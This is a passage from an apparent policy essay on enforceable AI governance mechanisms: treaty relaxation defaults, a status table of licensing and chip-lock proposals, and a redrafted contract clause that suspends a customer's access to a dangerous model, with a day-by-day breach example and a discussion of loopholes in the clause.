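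If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but ending the limits seems to be the wrong default. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the limits to end. A treaty more like the snapback would keep the limits until members agreed to lift them, though fewer governments might then sign.

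The table shows how far each mechanism has got.

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences on paper that expire, such as yearly US permission for chip factories in China | In use |
| Software that checks an AI agent's actions against a contract | Code and proofs published for one agent and one contract |
| A registry that ties AI agents to legal terms | Designed; empirical validation still open |
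| Licences added to existing AI chips by firmware | Proposed; may be possible |
| Locks and expiring rules built into new AI chips | Proposed; likely to take years |
| Relaxation conditions in a treaty to limit AI | Proposed |
| Escrow and automatic degradation to restrain a state | Speculative |

### The clause redrafted

The version below uses features that the companies could adopt now, without new chips. The Panel's three members would serve fixed terms, and neither company could dismiss them or set their pay.

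In one example of a suspension clause, only people on a staff list may use the model, each from a registered device. An auditor vets each person and keeps the list. If any other person or device signs in, or the auditor receives credible evidence that anyone else has used the model, the customer's access drops at once to a basic service limited to a fixed set of low-risk tasks, and the customer keeps paying full fees. The auditor must decide within five days whether there was a breach. If it finds none, full access returns and the customer gets a refund for those days. If it misses the deadline, basic service continues and a reserve auditor has five more days to decide. After a breach, full access returns once the auditor has tested the repair and confirmed that no unlisted person or device can sign in, and it must complete that test within two days of a request. Only a panel may waive a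 suspension, and only after the customer submits a repair plan. A waiver lasts up to 14 days, and the panel must publish it, with reasons, within one day. The panel may renew it once, but during the renewal only half the people on the staff list may sign in, and the auditor reads the logs every day. In an emergency that threatens life, the customer may restore full access for up to 72 hours by notifying the panel, but this access ends after 24 hours unless the panel confirms the emergency. On the first of each month, access drops to basic service unless the auditor has certified the sign-in controls or a waiver is in force. Any change that weakens these rules needs 90 days' notice and the panel's consent, and does not apply to earlier breaches.

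Under paragraph 2, the fees continue during a suspension, which removes the Developer's main reason to oppose one. The Developer might then want to invent breaches, so it has no part in deciding whether a breach occurred.

### The same breach, day by day

On 10 January, the Customer mentions that contractors will visit in March, and the Developer proposes to let them use the Model without vetting. Even if the Panel agrees, the change cannot take effect until 10 April.

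On 1 March, a contractor signs in on his own laptop with an employee's password. Because the device isn't registered, the Customer drops to Basic Service within minutes. Under the original clause, nothing would have happened until the Auditor's report on 3 March.

**2 March.** The Customer says that the laptop is a replacement which somebody forgot to register. The Auditor asks for proof of purchase.

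At 9 a.m. on 3 March, a cyberattack hits a hospital that relies on the Customer. The Customer notifies the Panel and immediately regains full access.

**4 March.** The Panel calls the hospital and confirms the emergency an hour before the access would have ended.

The 72 hours end at 9 a.m. on 6 March, and Basic Service returns. The same day, the last allowed for a finding, the Auditor establishes that the laptop belonged to the contractor and finds a breach.

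On 7 March, the Customer asks for a waiver because its new sign-in system will take about three weeks to install. The Panel could reasonably refuse, but it accepts the repair plan and grants a 14-day waiver. It publishes its reasons the next day.

**21 March.** The system isn't ready. The Panel renews the waiver until 4 April, and half the Customer's staff lose access.

**30 March.** The Customer finishes the work and asks for a test.

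**1 April.** The Auditor tries to sign in from an unregistered laptop and fails. It certifies the controls, and full access returns.

The Customer spent only about three of the 31 days on Basic Service, so most of the pressure came from the approaching limit and the tighter conditions. If the repair had failed, Basic Service would have returned on 4 April with no further waiver available. Under the original clause, the Developer could have kept renewing the waiver into the following year without requiring a repair.

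The new clause would have been much less effective if the contractor had sat beside an employee and dictated his questions. The log would have recorded a normal sign-in, and the Auditor would have learned of the breach only if somebody reported it. A lenient Panel could also undermine the clause by approving weak repair plans for every customer that asked.

The two companies could also avoid the clause by ending the contract and signing a new one without a Panel, and nothing in the old clause would stop them. A law could require such a clause in every contract for a model this dangerous, or a regulator could make it a condition of the Developer's permission to sell the Model.
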